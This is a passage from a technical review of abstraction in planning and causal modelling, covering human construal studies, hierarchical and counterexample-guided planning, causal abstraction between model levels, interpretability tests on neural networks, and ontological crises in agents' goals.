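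Banerjee and colleagues wanted to infer these biases from behaviour. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases in a small grid world and tried to recover the biases from the routes. They recovered a bias about traffic cones, where a collision carried a 10-point penalty, more accurately than one about parked cars, where the penalty was 100 points and the trip ended. The large penalty for hitting a car made most simulated drivers attend to cars whatever their bias. The researchers also applied the method to artificial agents in recorded traffic scenes, but not to human drivers. Adding habits makes the choice more realistic, but the method still requires a lot of computation because it has to assign a value to each possible construal.

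Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a way to avoid the search. In their model, the agent builds the construal while it plans:

1. The agent begins with only the goal, its own position and the cross in the middle of the maze.
2. It plans a route that takes account of what is in its construal so far.
3. It follows this route in imagination, and checks each next cell against the maze on the screen.
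4. If an obstacle is in the way, the agent adds it to the construal and plans a new route from that point.
5. It may forget obstacles that it hasn't needed for a while.

In the invented maze, suppose the agent is equally likely to plan to go all the way east first or all the way south first. If it chooses east, it reaches the goal without considering the wall. If it chooses south, it finds the wall at the first imagined step, adds it to its construal, and turns east. It never considers the crate. The route takes eight moves in both cases. The agent therefore represents the wall about half the time, whereas the ideal construal nearly always includes it.

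Chen and colleagues compared the methods on 40 randomly generated mazes, using a score that combined the length of the route, the amount of computation and the number of obstacles represented. The just-in-time method scored best under most assumptions about how heavily each should be penalized, and it represented fewer obstacles on average than value-guided construal. Value-guided construal scored best only if there was no penalty for computation and a small penalty for representing obstacles. Planning with the whole maze scored best if computation was penalized heavily and representing obstacles was penalized lightly.

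They also reanalysed all nine of Ho's planning experiments. The two models performed almost equally well for memory of the obstacles' positions, with correlations of 0.95 for just-in-time and 0.93 for value-guided construal. The gap was larger in two experiments where the obstacles were hidden until people moved the mouse over them (0.88 against 0.65, and 0.95 against 0.74). But a step-by-step method has an advantage in those two experiments, because nobody can judge whether an obstacle matters before uncovering it.

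A further experiment tested the two models where their predictions differ. People predicted which of five buckets a ball would land in after falling past a set of obstacles, then answered questions about where the obstacles had been. Some obstacles deflected the ball without changing the bucket it landed in. The value-guided model predicts that people will leave these out because they don't affect the answer. The just-in-time model predicts that people will remember them well because the imagined ball hits them. The predictions were reversed for other obstacles, which made a large difference to the answer but were on the ball's path only about half the time. People's memories correlated at 0.84 with the just-in-time predictions and at −0.65 with the value-guided ones.

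This is strong evidence against the value-guided model of how people predict a falling ball. It is less decisive for planning, where a person can avoid an obstacle by choosing a different route. A defender of value-guided construal could also say that someone imagining a fall has to represent each bounce to keep track of the ball, even if the bounces cancel out. That reply would make the theory more plausible, but also closer to the just-in-time account.

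Chen and colleagues' results shift the view towards a process account, since their agent revises its construal at each step. Their method works best when the whole scene stays visible and obstacles affect only what is close to them. Their tests also used static scenes, with one object to follow and few obstacles that mattered. Chen and colleagues suggest that people in familiar places may combine this method with prepared simplifications, such as a set of landmarks for crossing their home town.

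### What memory and awareness can reveal

Nearly all of this evidence depends on what people report or remember, which doesn't directly record the construal they planned with. Someone might briefly consider an obstacle, dismiss it and forget it, or remember one because it had an odd shape. One reviewer of the eLife study by da Silva Castanheira and colleagues objected that it relied on people's own ratings of awareness, and asked for objective evidence that attention to useless obstacles made planning worse.

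The researchers replied by comparing the ratings with other measures from Ho's experiments. The obstacles that people rated highly were mostly the ones others remembered correctly (a correlation of 0.86) and uncovered with the mouse (0.76). This agreement makes it unlikely that the ratings are just guesses about what ought to have mattered. But it doesn't show which process produced the pattern, because the two models' predictions for the memory experiment correlate at 0.95.

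The evidence about performance is more mixed. In the new eLife experiment, people solved mazes faster when the important obstacles were mostly on one side, which fits the idea that attention helps select obstacles. But they were also faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the ideal construal. The researchers suggest that people save time by concentrating on one side of a maze, a habit the ideal model leaves out. Performance also had little room to vary, since people solved 95 per cent of the mazes within 20 seconds and with few wasted moves. Harder mazes, where ignoring the wrong obstacle would often lead to a dead end, would show more clearly whether a better construal produces a better plan.

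## When to go down to more detail and when to come back up

A planner can follow a rule for when to go down to more detail, such as adding an obstacle to its construal only when an imagined route runs into it. On a fixed-scheme account, a planner with a good enough map doesn't need such a rule. If an engineer has proved that the courier robot can carry out every room-level plan cell by cell, the robot can choose its whole route from the room map. It still has to work out the individual moves, but doing so will never change the route. Without that proof, the route may lead to a locked door, so the robot needs a rule for when to look more closely and at what. It also needs to know when it can return to the coarse map, which researchers have studied much less.

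### Planning in outline first

Sacerdoti's *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (1974) presented ABSTRIPS, a program that plans in outline and then adds successively finer detail. It modifies an earlier planner, STRIPS, in which every action has preconditions (what must be true before the agent can take it) and effects. Planners of this kind make an outline by ignoring some preconditions, as Bacchus and Yang explain in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*.

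For example, the courier robot can go through the south door of the north-east room only if it is in that room and the door is open. If an outline ignores whether the door is open, the planner would find the route "east door, south door, hand over the parcel", then restore the condition and add "push the door open" before the south door. Each step of an outline may leave a gap like this, and the filled-in plan can serve as the outline for a still more detailed one. ABSTRIPS could define its levels from the STRIPS description of a task, and *An analysis of ABSTRIPS* calls it the first system to automate this.

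An outline can greatly reduce search. Suppose a plan takes twelve steps, with three possible actions at each. A search without an outline may have to cover 3¹², or 531,441, sequences. A planner that first looks for a four-step outline, with three choices per step, covers at most 3⁴, or 81. It then fills each of the four gaps with a three-step search of at most 27 sequences, which adds up to 108. The total is at most 189, about 2,800 times fewer.

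Knoblock's *Search reduction in hierarchical problem solving* (1991) showed that, under certain assumptions, a hierarchy reduces search from exponential in the length of the solution to linear. According to Bacchus and Yang's analysis, this requires more levels for longer plans, so that the gaps between steps that each level fills in stay the same size. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, meets this requirement easily because each disc can have its own level. In many other tasks, the number of levels stays the same however long the plan is, so the search still grows exponentially, though much more slowly than search without a hierarchy.

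### Outlines that lead nowhere

The figure of 189 assumes that the planner can fill in the first outline it finds. But one of the gaps may be impossible to fill, for instance because the south door is locked and the key is lost. The planner then has to backtrack, giving up the outline and looking for another. If the gaps are independent, most of the saving remains, because even trying all 81 outlines covers at most 8,829 sequences (81 + 81 × 108).

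Planning takes more search when the gaps affect each other. The quickest way across the first room might use so much of the robot's battery that it can't cross the third, so the planner has to solve both gaps together. If all four gaps interact, filling in a single outline can take as much search as planning without one. Trying all 81 outlines could then cover about 43 million sequences, 81 times as many as the flat search. According to *An analysis of ABSTRIPS*, the program chose its levels as if the details were independent, and it could slow a planner down when they weren't.

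In *The Downward Refinement Property*, Bacchus and Yang (1991) say a hierarchy has the *downward refinement property* if, whenever a task has a concrete solution, the planner can refine every abstract solution into a concrete one without backtracking to a higher level. They also give conditions that guarantee the property and that a program can check efficiently, though a hierarchy that fails the check may still have the property.

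In the longer paper, Bacchus and Yang say that hierarchies often lack this property in practice. In their experiments, abstraction helped only when the planner could fill in most of its outlines; otherwise it sometimes slowed planning. To explain this, they built a model in which each outline has *B* possible versions at the next level down, and the planner can fill in any given outline with probability *p*.

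Suppose the planner has started on an outline that will turn out to lead nowhere. It examines the outline, and with probability *p* it manages to refine it one level. It then has to examine all *B* of the more detailed versions, which also lead nowhere. The expected number of outlines it examines before giving up is

1 + *pB* + (*pB*)² + (*pB*)³ + …

with one term for each level. With four levels and *B* = 10, the planner examines about 1.9 outlines if *p* is 0.05 and 156 if *p* is 0.5. If *p* is 1, no outline leads nowhere.

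Planning therefore takes the most work when *p* is between 1/*B* and 1, especially towards the middle of that range. Below 1/*B*, most outlines fail quickly. When *p* is close to 1, bad outlines take a long time to detect but are rare. Bacchus and Yang don't expect the low range to be much use in practice, because *B* is usually large and few hierarchies have a *p* below 1/*B*.

Their analysis also applies to the order in which a planner should add details. If *p* differs between levels, the planner usually does better when outlines become more likely to succeed on the way down, because it then wastes less work on plans that fail late. For example, a courier robot should check for locked doors before it plans individual moves. Bacchus and Yang used these results in a program called HIGHPOINT, which tests and improves the hierarchies produced by an earlier program, ALPINE. They report that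 the improved hierarchies make planning significantly faster.

The model treats each outline's failure as independent of the others. In a real building, one locked door makes every outline that goes through it fail, so a planner that works out why one outline failed can avoid many other bad outlines.

### Adding detail where a plan fails

*Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* uses each failure to correct the abstraction. It comes from model checking, where a program tests whether a system can ever misbehave. Seipp and Helmert (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Cartesian Abstraction Refinement for Classical Planning*, adapted it to planning. Their version works as follows:

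1. Start with one abstract state that covers every concrete state.
2. Find the cheapest plan in the abstract model.
3. Try the plan step by step in the concrete model, from the actual starting state.
4. Stop at the first failure. The next action may be impossible, it may lead somewhere other than the abstract state the plan requires, or the plan may end without reaching the goal.
5. Split the abstract state in which the failure happened. Put the concrete state that the agent reached in one part, and the states from which the plan could have continued in the other.
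6. Go back to step 2. Finish when a plan works, when the abstract model has no plan (in which case the concrete task has none either), or when time or memory runs out.

Suppose the courier robot starts in the north-west room without a key and has to reach the south-east room. Builders have closed the doorway from the south-west room, and the door from the north-east room, where the key hangs, is locked. The concrete description here records only which room the robot is in and whether it has the key, so there are eight concrete states. The robot loses one point each time it goes through a door or takes the key.

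| Round | Abstract states | Cheapest abstract plan | Cost | First failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One state for everything | Do nothing | 0 | The robot isn't in the south-east room |
| 2 | South-east; the other three rooms | Go through the locked door | 1 | The robot is in the wrong room and has no key |
| 3 | South-east; north-east; the two western rooms | Go east, then through the locked door | 2 | The robot reaches the locked door without the key |
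| 4 | As in round 3, but with north-east split by whether the robot has the key | Go east, arriving with the key, then through the locked door | 2 | The robot arrives without the key |
| 5 | As in round 4, but with the western rooms also split by the key | Go east, take the key, go through the locked door | 3 | None |

In round 2, Seipp and Helmert's program could split the abstract state by room or by key. It chooses the variable it has already refined most in that state, which here is the room. This rule clearly did better than choosing at random.

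In the abstract plan from round 4, the robot goes through a door and comes out with a key it never picked up. The abstract model allows this because its state for the western rooms still covers both having the key and not having it. Abel's partly merged hallway failed for the same reason. Here the program repairs the model with one more split.

The final model has five abstract states instead of eight. It never separates the two western rooms, and it doesn't track the key once the robot is in the south-east room. Many other planners use *pattern databases*, which include a variable everywhere or leave it out everywhere. Each refinement of a pattern database at least doubles the number of abstract states, whereas each split in Seipp and Helmert's method adds only one state.

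The costs in the table never exceed the true cost of three points. Every concrete plan has a matching abstract plan with the same cost, so the lowest-cost abstract plan can't cost more than the lowest-cost concrete one. Splitting a state can raise this estimate but can't lower it. The planner can therefore stop refining at any time and use the unfinished abstraction to compute a lower bound on cost. It can then search at the concrete level and postpone any route whose cost so far plus the estimated remainder is high.

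Seipp and Helmert tested the method on tasks from past International Planning Competitions. A single abstraction was competitive in only a few kinds of task, and its estimates improved more and more slowly as the program refined it further. Running the loop several times on the same task and combining the results solved slightly fewer tasks than using one abstraction, because the abstractions mostly covered the same parts of the task. The method did much better when each abstraction had a different focus, such as one part of the goal or a fact that every plan must make true along the way. It then outperformed other leading abstraction methods in many kinds of task. These results suggest that a planner should not keep refining one description until it is good enough, since the same effort may achieve more on another.

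Which failure gets repaired also matters. An abstract model usually has many optimal plans, and the 2018 program tested an arbitrary one. Speck and Seipp (2022), in *New Refinement Strategies for Cartesian Abstractions*, show that a better-informed choice is critical in theory and in practice. They also found a way to try all the optimal abstract plans in the concrete task at the same time.

### Proving that an outline will work

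An engineer can try to prevent failures by proving that the two levels fit together. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance, 2025) describes an earlier framework for doing this. The framework represents an agent's possible behaviour in an abstract theory and a concrete theory, and links them by a *refinement mapping*. The mapping translates each abstract action into a small program of concrete actions, and each abstract fact into a condition on concrete facts. For the courier robot, "go through the south door" might become "walk to the door, unlock it if necessary, and walk through".

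An abstraction is *sound* if, whenever the abstract theory implies that a sequence of actions is possible and achieves some result, the concrete theory implies that there is a way to carry out the sequence and get that result. A room map that treats every door as open is unsound if one of them might be locked.

*Completeness* is the reverse requirement. If the concrete theory implies that some way of carrying out an abstract plan will work, the abstract theory must imply that the plan works. Suppose the concrete theory specifies that the south door is unlocked, but the abstract theory doesn't specify whether it is locked. The abstract theory can still be sound, because it implies nothing false, but it isn't complete, because it can't show that the route through the south door will succeed. A sound abstract theory that settles every fact about the starting situation is also complete, provided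 that the concrete theory is consistent.

Soundness also deals with the battery problem, because the two levels must still match after an abstract action, however the robot carries it out. The robot therefore can't cross the first room in a way that makes the rest of a guaranteed plan impossible. This requirement makes soundness harder to prove, since the engineer has to check that the levels match after every possible sequence of abstract actions.

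The framework gives a test for soundness but no method for finding an abstraction that suits a particular purpose. Banihashemi and colleagues tested whether a language model could write one. They gave GPT-4o a planning task in a standard formal language and a purpose in ordinary words, then asked for an abstract version of the task. Some purposes required merging alternatives, such as booking a hotel and booking an Airbnb. Others required merging consecutive steps, such as entering a username and then a password, or dropping a detail, such as the view from a hotel room. The tasks were new, so GPT-4o could not have seen them in training. Planning software and human experts checked its answers.

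GPT-4o made almost no errors when it only had to drop a detail. It made more mistakes when it had to merge actions, and the hardest cases combined alternatives with sequences. It was better at abstracting actions than the facts those actions change. The researchers conclude that it can generally produce useful abstractions in simple settings.

This falls well short of proving that the abstractions are sound, because the researchers didn't ask GPT-4o for a refinement mapping or formally verify its answers. A planner can find a plan that is valid in the abstract task but that the agent could never carry out in the concrete one. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but their abstractions would still need the same proof.

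### When the detailed model is wrong

Soundness proofs and counterexample-guided refinement both assume the concrete model is correct. If a robot's cell map shows a locked door as open, the robot can check its route against the map, find no error, and still be blocked by the door.

*Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes TheoryCoder, a program that learns a concrete model of simple video games while playing them. It starts with general abstract actions, such as "move to" and "push to", which the researchers assume it has already learned. A language model then writes a Python program that predicts how each basic move will change the game.

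TheoryCoder plans at both levels. A standard planner finds a sequence of abstract actions that should reach the goal. A second search then uses the Python program to find basic moves that carry out those actions, checking shorter sequences first. If the game doesn't behave as predicted, the language model receives the predicted and actual results and revises the program. TheoryCoder can also try abstract actions just to learn what they do.

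One of the games is *Baba Is You*, in which players change the rules by pushing words into sentences. In an example from Ahmed and colleagues, TheoryCoder forms the sentence "rock is flag". Its model predicts that the rock will stay a rock, but in the game it turns into a flag. The language model can correct the model by adding a few lines that replace rocks with flags whenever that sentence is in force.

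Seipp and Helmert's program corrects the abstract model to fit the concrete one, while TheoryCoder keeps its abstract actions and corrects the concrete model. Each is built on the assumption that the error is in the model it corrects. But as Demski and Garrabrant point out, a contradiction may be a sign of an error in either model. For example, if a game allowed a kind of move that none of TheoryCoder's abstract actions covered, correcting the concrete model's Python code might not be enough.

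Ahmed and colleagues report that TheoryCoder learned from less experience, generalised better to new situations, and succeeded more often than language models that planned directly. Tests with parts of the system removed also showed that the abstract level helped. For comparison, they cite earlier work in which language-model agents made 50 per cent progress or less in most of the game environments tested. That work dates from 2024, so TheoryCoder's advantage over current models may be smaller.

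### Dropping detail again

An agent that plans in outline routinely returns to the coarse level. When the courier robot has crossed one room, it takes the next room from its outline, much as an agent chooses again when an option ends. But this only ends the detailed moves for one step. It doesn't merge states that the agent has split, and Seipp and Helmert's program never merges split states either.

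An unnecessary detail is harder to notice than a missing one. A missing detail can make a plan fail, and the failure shows the agent where to look. Suppose someone now leaves the locked door permanently open. Whether the robot has the key no longer matters, but a robot that keeps track of the key will still complete every delivery while doing more computing than it needs to.

Merging can also keep the refinement loop from finishing. Without merging, the loop is certain to finish because each round splits a state and the number of concrete states is finite. A program that also merges states might drop the key from its description, fail at the door, restore the key, and then drop it again. It could avoid this by merging states only between errands.

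An agent can find unnecessary detail by applying bisimulation, the exact test for merging, to states it split earlier. If the two halves pass, the split is no longer useful. With the door permanently open, states that differ only in the key pass this test in every room. Seipp and Helmert's program already stores its past splits in a tree, which it uses to find the abstract state for any concrete state. It could undo a recent split by removing two branches and recalculating the nearby connections and costs. But the test also takes computing time, and it applies only to the tasks the agent checks.

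In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes that agents keep updating an estimate of how far their abstract model departs from the real environment. In one example, a warehouse robot trained mainly in one corridor finds a shortcut it has seldom used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts there. A checking program would mark the shortcut as uncertified. Elsewhere, the estimated error would determine how far ahead the robot could plan with its model.

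This is a proposal for research, and Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of abstraction error tend to be too cautious and often assume that the agent's experience won't change. If researchers can improve these estimates, the robot could infer from a falling error that it can rely on its coarse model for longer stretches, but the error wouldn't show which of the details it already tracks have become useless.

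The just-in-time model of human planning uses a simpler rule, under which the agent forgets any obstacle it has not needed for a while. This takes almost no computing, and forgetting an obstacle too soon does little harm as long as the scene stays visible, because the agent can look again.

For a robot that can't look again so easily, the decision depends on how long it expects to manage without the detail. Suppose tracking the key adds 0.2 seconds of planning to each errand, and a robot that has stopped tracking it loses five seconds when it next meets a locked door and has to split its states again. Ignoring the key then saves time overall only if the robot completes more than 25 errands before it meets a locked door. If it discovers the problem only after crossing the building with a parcel, it may lose several minutes, which would take hundreds of errands without a locked door to recover.

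## What it takes for two levels of description to agree

An agent that splits and merges abstract states has to know whether its coarse description still agrees with the fine one. If the agent only watches the world, the two descriptions only need to give the same predictions. If it acts, they also have to agree about the effects of *interventions*, which set a variable to a value from outside. Suppose a caretaker switches on the corridor lights every morning when he unlocks the doors. A courier robot can predict perfectly from the lights whether the doors are unlocked, but it can't unlock a door by switching on a light.

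### Two diets with the same total

Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and put patients on diets that raised or lowered it. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) recount in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* that some studies found a higher total increased the risk, while others found it reduced the risk. The total adds together two types, LDL and HDL. The current consensus is that LDL raises the risk and HDL lowers it, so a diet's effect depends on which type it changes.

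Some invented numbers show the conflict. Let the risk, in arbitrary units, be twice the LDL level minus the HDL level.

| LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 190 | 50 | 240 | 330 |
| 150 | 90 | 240 | 210 |

Setting total cholesterol to 200 has no single effect on risk, because the total could be 150 LDL and 50 HDL, with a risk of 250, or 100 of each, with a risk of 100. The effect of raising the total also depends on which type is added. If a patient who starts at 150 LDL and 50 HDL goes up to a total of 240, the risk rises to 330 if the extra 40 is LDL and falls to 210 if it is HDL.

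Total cholesterol may still predict risk very well. If everyone on an ordinary diet has three times as much LDL as HDL, the risk is always 1.25 times the total, and a doctor who only reads blood tests will never see an error. This rule fails when the doctor prescribes a diet that changes the ratio.

### Matching interventions as well as states

A *causal model* consists of variables and equations that give each variable's value from other variables and outside influences. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value. Rubenstein and colleagues compare two causal models using an abstraction map τ, from concrete states to abstract ones, and another map ω, from concrete interventions to abstract ones. Let *L*(*i*) be the probabilities of the concrete states after intervention *i*, and *H*(*j*) the probabilities of the abstract states after intervention *j*. The abstract model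 is an *exact transformation* of the concrete one if, for every allowed intervention *i*,

τ(*L*(*i*)) = *H*(ω(*i*))

This resembles the earlier test of stepping and then coarsening, with interventions in place of steps. Intervening in the concrete model and then mapping the result to the abstract model has to give the same probabilities as making the matching intervention in the abstract model. Total cholesterol fails because ω maps both "150 and 50" and "100 and 100" to "set the total to 200". The concrete model gives different risks for these two interventions, but the abstract model can give only one.

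Rubenstein and colleagues also require ω to preserve the order of interventions. If an agent can add one concrete intervention to another without undoing anything, the same must hold for their abstract counterparts. Suppose a room has two lit bulbs and the abstract model records only how many are lit. Removing one bulb corresponds to setting the number to one, and removing both to setting it to zero. Someone who has removed one bulb can remove the other without undoing the first removal, but setting the number to zero undoes setting it to one, so this mapping doesn't meet the requirement.

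Sums and averages can pass the test. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, for one kind of linear model, averages work if every fine-level cause has the same total effect on the outcomes. If LDL and HDL both raised the risk by two per unit, the risk would be twice the total cholesterol, whatever the mix of LDL and HDL.

Restricting the interventions can also help two levels agree. If every allowed diet keeps LDL at three times HDL, the rule "risk is 1.25 times the total" is right for all of them. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that their examples would stop being exact if they allowed more interventions. Whether two levels agree therefore depends partly on what the agent can do.

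### Keeping unrelated models from passing

Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue in *Abstracting Causal Models* that this definition is too permissive. One of their examples is like two buildings with two lamps each. In one building, the second lamp copies the first, and the only allowed action is to set the first lamp. In the other, the lamps are independent, and the only allowed action is to set both to the same state. If ω pairs these two actions, each building's model counts as an abstraction of the other, even though the lamps are wired differently.

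The trouble comes from choosing ω separately from τ, so Beckers and Halpern make τ determine ω. A concrete intervention matches an abstract one only if τ maps the concrete states it allows onto exactly the abstract states that the abstract one allows. Setting LDL to 150 and HDL to 50 therefore matches "set the total to 200". Setting only LDL to 150 matches nothing, because the total could still be anything from 150 up. They also require at least one concrete state to map to each abstract state, so the abstract model can't contain possibilities that the concrete one lacks.

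Beckers and Halpern's strictest version, *constructive abstraction*, sorts the concrete variables into separate clusters, each of which determines one abstract variable. The model may drop any leftover variables. They expect this version to be the most useful in practice, but some sensible abstractions don't fit it. For example, an object's mass, speed and height determine its kinetic and potential energy, but mass contributes to both, so the clusters would overlap. The energy description still works if the agent always sets mass, speed and height together.

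### Measuring how far apart the levels are

Few scientific models pass an exact test. The ideal gas law is slightly wrong for real gases, and a model that reduces winds and sea temperatures across the Pacific to a few states such as El Niño gives only approximate predictions. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) measure the error as the distance between the results of the two routes to the abstract level. Their basic measure is the largest such distance across all allowed interventions and background conditions.

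This lets us compare two rules for a total of 200, which diets can produce as either 150 and 50 or 100 and 100. Suppose 90 per cent of the diets that reach this total produce 150 and 50.

| Predicted risk | Error for 150 and 50 | Error for 100 and 100 | Largest error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 15 |
| 175 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

A cautious doctor would predict 175, which is wrong for every patient but keeps the largest error to 75, the lowest possible. A doctor who wants a low average error would predict 250. Beckers and colleagues also define a measure for people who care only about serious errors. If an error of 100 or more is serious, predicting 250 has a 10 per cent chance of a serious error, while predicting 175 has none.

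The average depends on how people usually carry out an intervention. Beckers and colleagues give the example of heating a room to 70°F. In principle, someone could superheat one corner and freeze the rest, but a heater with a fan will almost always spread the warmth fairly evenly. A worst-case measure would count the unevenly heated room against describing a room by a single temperature, while a weighted average would almost ignore it.

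The user also has to choose how to measure distance, since an error that matters to one researcher may not matter to another. A small error at the concrete level can also become a large one at the abstract level. If the courier robot is in a doorway and its cell map misplaces it by one cell, the room map may put it in the wrong room.

### Testing what a neural network computes

Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied constructive abstraction to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The network is the concrete model, and a simple algorithm it might be carrying out is the abstract one. In one of their later tests, the network receives two pairs of short lists of numbers and should answer yes if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

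To test whether the network does this, a researcher swaps part of its internal activity:

1. Give the network an input in which the first pair matches and the second doesn't. The right answer is no.
2. Give it another input, in which the first pair doesn't match, and record the activity that supposedly represents this result.
3. Run the original input again with the recorded activity swapped in.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. It now has two pairs that don't match, so it answers yes. Check whether the network does too.

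*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps on which the network gives the algorithm's answer. A network may spread one result over many neurons, so Geiger and colleagues developed *distributed alignment search*, which trains a linear map that works like a rotation to find new axes for a layer's activity. The researcher then swaps values along some of these axes instead of swapping whole neurons.

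Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, repeated this experiment on a three-layer network that answered over 99 per cent of ordinary inputs correctly. Like Geiger and colleagues, they found that with linear maps the match with the algorithm was substantially worse in the third layer, perhaps because the separate results for the two pairs were harder to isolate there. When they tested an algorithm that copies the first list and works out the answer from there, accuracy stayed around 50 per cent, roughly what guessing gives on a yes-or-no question.

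### Maps that can find almost any algorithm

The drop in the third layer disappeared when Sutter and colleagues used a more powerful, non-linear map. More worryingly, the most complex maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy on untrained networks with random connections.

They also prove that, under a few further assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task if the map can be any reversible function. Two of these assumptions explain why. Every layer must keep enough information to identify the input, and for every possible output, each layer must have some pattern of activity that produces it. A complicated enough map can then do the computation that the test is meant to find in the network, by working out the input from the activity and arranging for each swap to produce the activity that leads to the algorithm's answer.

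The theorem assumes that the network performs the task, but in another experiment the match appeared in networks that did not. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The model has to predict who receives it. The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and uses it to pick the recipient. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. With the non-linear map, the match was perfect even in randomly initialised models of every size. Oddly, in the smallest models the match was worse after training than before.

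Not every match was easy to find. The algorithm that copies the first list stayed near 50 per cent even with the non-linear map, which Sutter and colleagues think was too small for it. But the results still show that a high score is little evidence of a match unless something limits the map.

### Which limits would rescue the test

One reply is to require the map to work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. They describe their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, since the map it constructs depends on perfect information about the network. But the new cases have to differ enough from the training data, because the maps in their main experiments also worked on test data they had not been trained on.

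Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map came close to a perfect match only after full training, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's performance. The non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout, although the model only started to perform the task after about 3,000 training steps. This favours linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the preference formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned some of the task too.

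Linear maps also miss anything a network represents non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear form, but reports no known case of a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Other researchers question whether arbitrary linear maps are strict enough. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) limits the size of its linear maps, which prevents them from magnifying small differences.

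*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can mislead. Its example is a hypothetical language model in which one direction of activity controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. The model also has an added neuron that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman, but the neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A linear map can still combine the neuron's activity with the direction that controls the verb.

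Suppose activity along the number direction is −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and the extra neuron's activity is −2 for a man and +2 for a woman. A linear map can use an axis halfway between the number direction and the extra neuron. If a researcher takes a sentence about one man and replaces its value along this axis with the value from a sentence about one woman, both activities rise by 2. Activity along the number direction goes from −1 to +1, and the verb changes from "is" to "are". The test then seems to show that the model uses gender to choose the verb, although it never does.

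Sutter, Yao and their colleagues found such features in real models. Their experiments covered grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, and used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching under intervention is necessary but not sufficient. They also note that Wu and colleagues, replying in 2024 to an earlier version of this worry, argued that an intervention isn't necessarily misleading just because it uses directions that normally have no effect on the output.

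The best available limit is probably to allow only a linear map, which a researcher fits on some inputs and tests on clearly different ones. The same kind of map should also score badly on an untrained copy of the network, which has no learned algorithm to find. Neither check rules out the false gender feature. To test for it, the researcher could change only the activity that registers gender. If the verb stays the same, the model isn't using gender to choose it. The result may be less clear in real networks, because unused directions are seldom as isolated as the imaginary neuron, and it is hard to define when two directions operate independently.

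### Finding out which level is wrong

An error measure helps an agent interpret a disagreement between levels. If the abstract model is known to be within 10 units for a set of diets, a disagreement of 5 units is no reason to change anything. A disagreement of 90 units means that the diet is outside that set or that one of the models is wrong.

An intervention on which the models disagree can show which one is wrong. Suppose a patient at 150 and 50 adds 40 units of HDL. The rule based on the total predicts a risk of 300, and the detailed model predicts 210. If the risk is about 210, the total is the wrong variable for this diet. If it is about 300, the detailed model is wrong about HDL. A risk of 400 would be evidence against both.

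The forum post *Reducing Agents* applies similar reasoning to descriptions of behaviour, using the example of a robot that scans its surroundings with a camera and fires a laser at anything blue enough. Saying that the robot wants to get rid of blue things predicts its behaviour well in ordinary conditions. But if someone covers the camera with a lens that inverts colours, the robot shoots at yellow things. It doesn't remove the lens or correct for it, because its program contains nothing about lenses. The post accepts the coarse description where it is known to work, provided that people know where it fails and what to use instead.

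### When a better model leaves out what the agent wants

A new model of the world can disrupt an agent's goals as well as its predictions. When an agent replaces its old model, its original goal may not be well-defined in the new one, and the agent has to resolve this before it can plan towards its goals. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this problem an *ontological crisis* and argues that the agent needs a well-defined procedure for resolving it.

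For example, a boiler controller might have the goal of keeping as much caloric as possible in a tank. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that heat was a fluid, which they called caloric. If the controller learns that heat comes from the motion of molecules, its new model has no caloric in it, and the goal no longer ranks one state of the tank above another. The obvious repair is to replace "caloric" with "heat", but this gives the controller reasons to do things that the old goal didn't, such as creating friction. Caloric was supposed to be impossible to create, while friction can produce heat for as long as something keeps moving.

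Water is an easier case. People still wanted water after chemists discovered that it was H₂O. The old description works as an abstraction of the new one, because a map can send any large amount of liquid H₂O to "water", and pouring or boiling it has the same everyday results at both levels. The new model also covers interventions that the old one didn't, such as splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen with an electric current. The two models therefore don't make all the same predictions, so the theorem on translating natural latents doesn't apply. Agreement about the old interventions may be enough to keep the concept.

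A goal stated simply as "water" doesn't settle every new case. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen but looks and pours like ordinary water. It would do for an ornamental pond, but it harms animals if it replaces too much of the water in their bodies. Someone with that goal has to decide what they wanted the water for.

Philosophers set a much higher standard for translating a whole level. List (2022), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, says that one language reduces to another if every sentence in the first has an equivalent in the second and the translation preserves logical relations. Even chemistry's reduction to physics in this sense is controversial. An agent only has to translate the terms in its goals and plans.

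On a fixed-scheme account, an engineer should decide in advance which interventions the map covers and how much error is acceptable, then check that the two levels agree within those limits. The system should stop or ask for help when it goes outside them. If a better model makes a goal unclear, the engineer should restate the goal before the system acts on it. This approach is safer when mistakes are serious, but the system may have to stop often in a changing environment.

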